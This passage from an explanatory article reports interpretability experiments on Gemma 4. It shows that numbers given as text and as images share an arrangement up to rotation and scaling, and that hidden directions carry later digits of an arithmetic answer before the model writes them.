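R contains the 22 directions, and multiplying the activity by Rᵀ gives its position along each of them. The swap succeeds if the model writes 52 instead of 31. It succeeded in about 83% to 86% of trials with text and 69% to 75% with images.

Juan and colleagues then used the directions they had learned from text on sums in images, and the reverse. Because images were harder to control in the first place, they measured the result relative to what the new condition's own directions could achieve:

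recovery = (success with borrowed directions − success with random directions) ÷ (success with own directions − success with random directions)

If the images' own directions worked 75% of the time, borrowed ones 25% and random ones never, recovery would be 33%. Recovery averaged 77.3% when only the operation changed, say from text addition to text subtraction, and 53.2% when only the modality changed. Over all pairs that differed in modality, including those that also differed in operation, it was 45.5%. The model was therefore using partly different directions for numbers given as text and numbers shown in images.

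### Two maps of the same town

The directions could differ even if the numbers had the same arrangement. Similarly, two maps of a town might differ only because one has north at the top and the other is turned sideways and printed smaller. The church has different coordinates on each, but if you turn and enlarge the second map, it fits the first.

To test for this, Juan and colleagues measured how the activity changed between pairs of answers, such as from 31 to 52, in both text and images. They looked for one rotation Q and one scaling factor α that turned the changes in text into the changes in images:

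change in images ≈ α × Q × change in text

They fitted Q and α on some sums and tested them on others. In the test, they took the change from the text version, rotated and rescaled it, and applied it to the image version. The table shows the average recovery in both directions when the modality changed but the operation stayed the same.

| How the change carried over | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Borrowed directions, no fitting | 53.2% |
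| Rescaling without the fitted rotation | 0.6% |
| Rotation only | 71.8% |
| Rotation and rescaling | 91.4% |
| Any linear map | 96.3% |

A rotation and one scaling factor worked almost as well as a map with no such restrictions, so the numbers had nearly the same arrangement in text and images. The scaling factor from text to images was about 0.65, so the arrangement was about a third smaller in images.

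Part of the improvement from 53.2% to 91.4% may come from using directions already learned for the new modality. In the first case, the researchers had only the other modality's directions. In the second, they took the change from the other modality but applied it along the new modality's own directions. The rotation has to match up axes that training placed in an arbitrary order, which is why rescaling alone did nothing. But a random rotation didn't work either, so the result does depend on pairing the right numbers.

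Further tests make a lucky fit less likely. The researchers tried two ways of mapping between tasks that differ in both modality and operation, such as text addition and image subtraction. They either fitted one map directly or combined a map for the change of modality with a map for the change of operation. The direct maps recovered 80.7%, and the combined maps 79.9%.

"The same pattern" can therefore mean that two inputs produce activity along the same directions, or only that the numbers have the same arrangement along different directions. Gemma 4's patterns were largely different in the first sense but the same in the second. An input count based on distance from a text-based reference pattern could therefore miss the image version, even though the model represents the numbers in much the same way. A tester could rotate the patterns before comparing them, but a rotation in 22 dimensions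 has 231 adjustable quantities and could fit a few examples by accident, so the tester would have to check it on new inputs, as Juan and colleagues did.

### More than the next digit

The patterns might also match merely because the model was preparing the same output. Gemma 4 writes numbers one digit at a time, and in all four conditions with the answer 52, it was about to write a 5. Similarly, the patients' concept cells might have fired because the patients were preparing to say a name.

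Juan and colleagues could isolate this preparation because they knew how the model chooses a digit. Its last step compares the activity with a stored direction for each token. Choosing among ten digits depends only on the differences between their directions, and those differences span nine dimensions. The researchers therefore divided their 22 directions into nine that the last step can use to choose a digit and 13 that it can't.

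Swapping answers worked less than 1% of the time when the researchers removed the component that affects the choice of digit, compared with 34% to 79% of the time when they removed nine random dimensions instead. So the model needed that component to write the answer.

But the 13 hidden directions also contained the number. The researchers fitted rotations between conditions using 80 of the 100 possible answers, then tried to identify the other 20. They picked the right number 75.5% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing and 38.3% for 13 random directions that were also hidden from the last step. The 20 numbers were left out when fitting the rotations, but they had been included in the earlier training that found the directions. The match between text and images was therefore not just a sign that the model was about to write the same digit.

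Changing only the hidden directions made the model write the other answer in just 3% to 6% of trials. To find out what these directions do, the researchers combined parts of two answers with the same first digit, such as 52 and 57. They set the nine visible directions to match 52 and the 13 hidden ones to match 57. The model still wrote 5 first, with almost the same probability as before, but in 69.2% of trials the complete answer was 57. That figure fell to 8.9% when the hidden directions came from an unrelated number. In a separate test, the researchers supplied the shared first digit, and the model's top choice for the next digit matched the number used for the hidden directions 77.6% of the time.

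Gemma 4 thus appears to work out the whole answer before writing any of it, and to keep the rest of the answer in a form that doesn't affect the digit it is writing. Tracing the second step through the network showed that the hidden number began to affect the choice of digit at layer 45, after the model had looked back at the altered activity.

This rules out the digit being written now as the only explanation, but the hidden directions might still represent the next digit ("a 7 comes later") more than the quantity 57. In another trial, the researchers combined the visible directions from 52 with the hidden ones from 67, and the model wrote 57 about half the time. They also found the same arrangement when the model only had to repeat a number. Both results would make sense if the pattern represented which numeral to write.

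Some evidence suggests that the model represents how numbers relate to each other. Juan and colleagues used text addition alone to learn a rotation that moves each number's pattern to the next number's, such as from 52 to 53. The same rotation found the right neighbour for 65% to 70% of new numbers in all four conditions. But when they used it to steer the model, it produced the complete next number only 9.5% of the time. A more direct test would be to swap the hidden pattern and ask the model whether the answer is odd, or have it write the answer in words. If the swap changed those responses too, the pattern would have to be more than a stored string of digits.

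The researchers found the same main results in a second model, Ministral 3, which has 14 billion weights. They left out multiplication because its patterns were spread more widely across the network. The images are a bigger limitation, since each showed a typed sum in black on white. The model had to read the digits but never had to recognise 52 from a picture of 52 apples, or connect a concept with a drawing without writing, as it would in PhysiCo.
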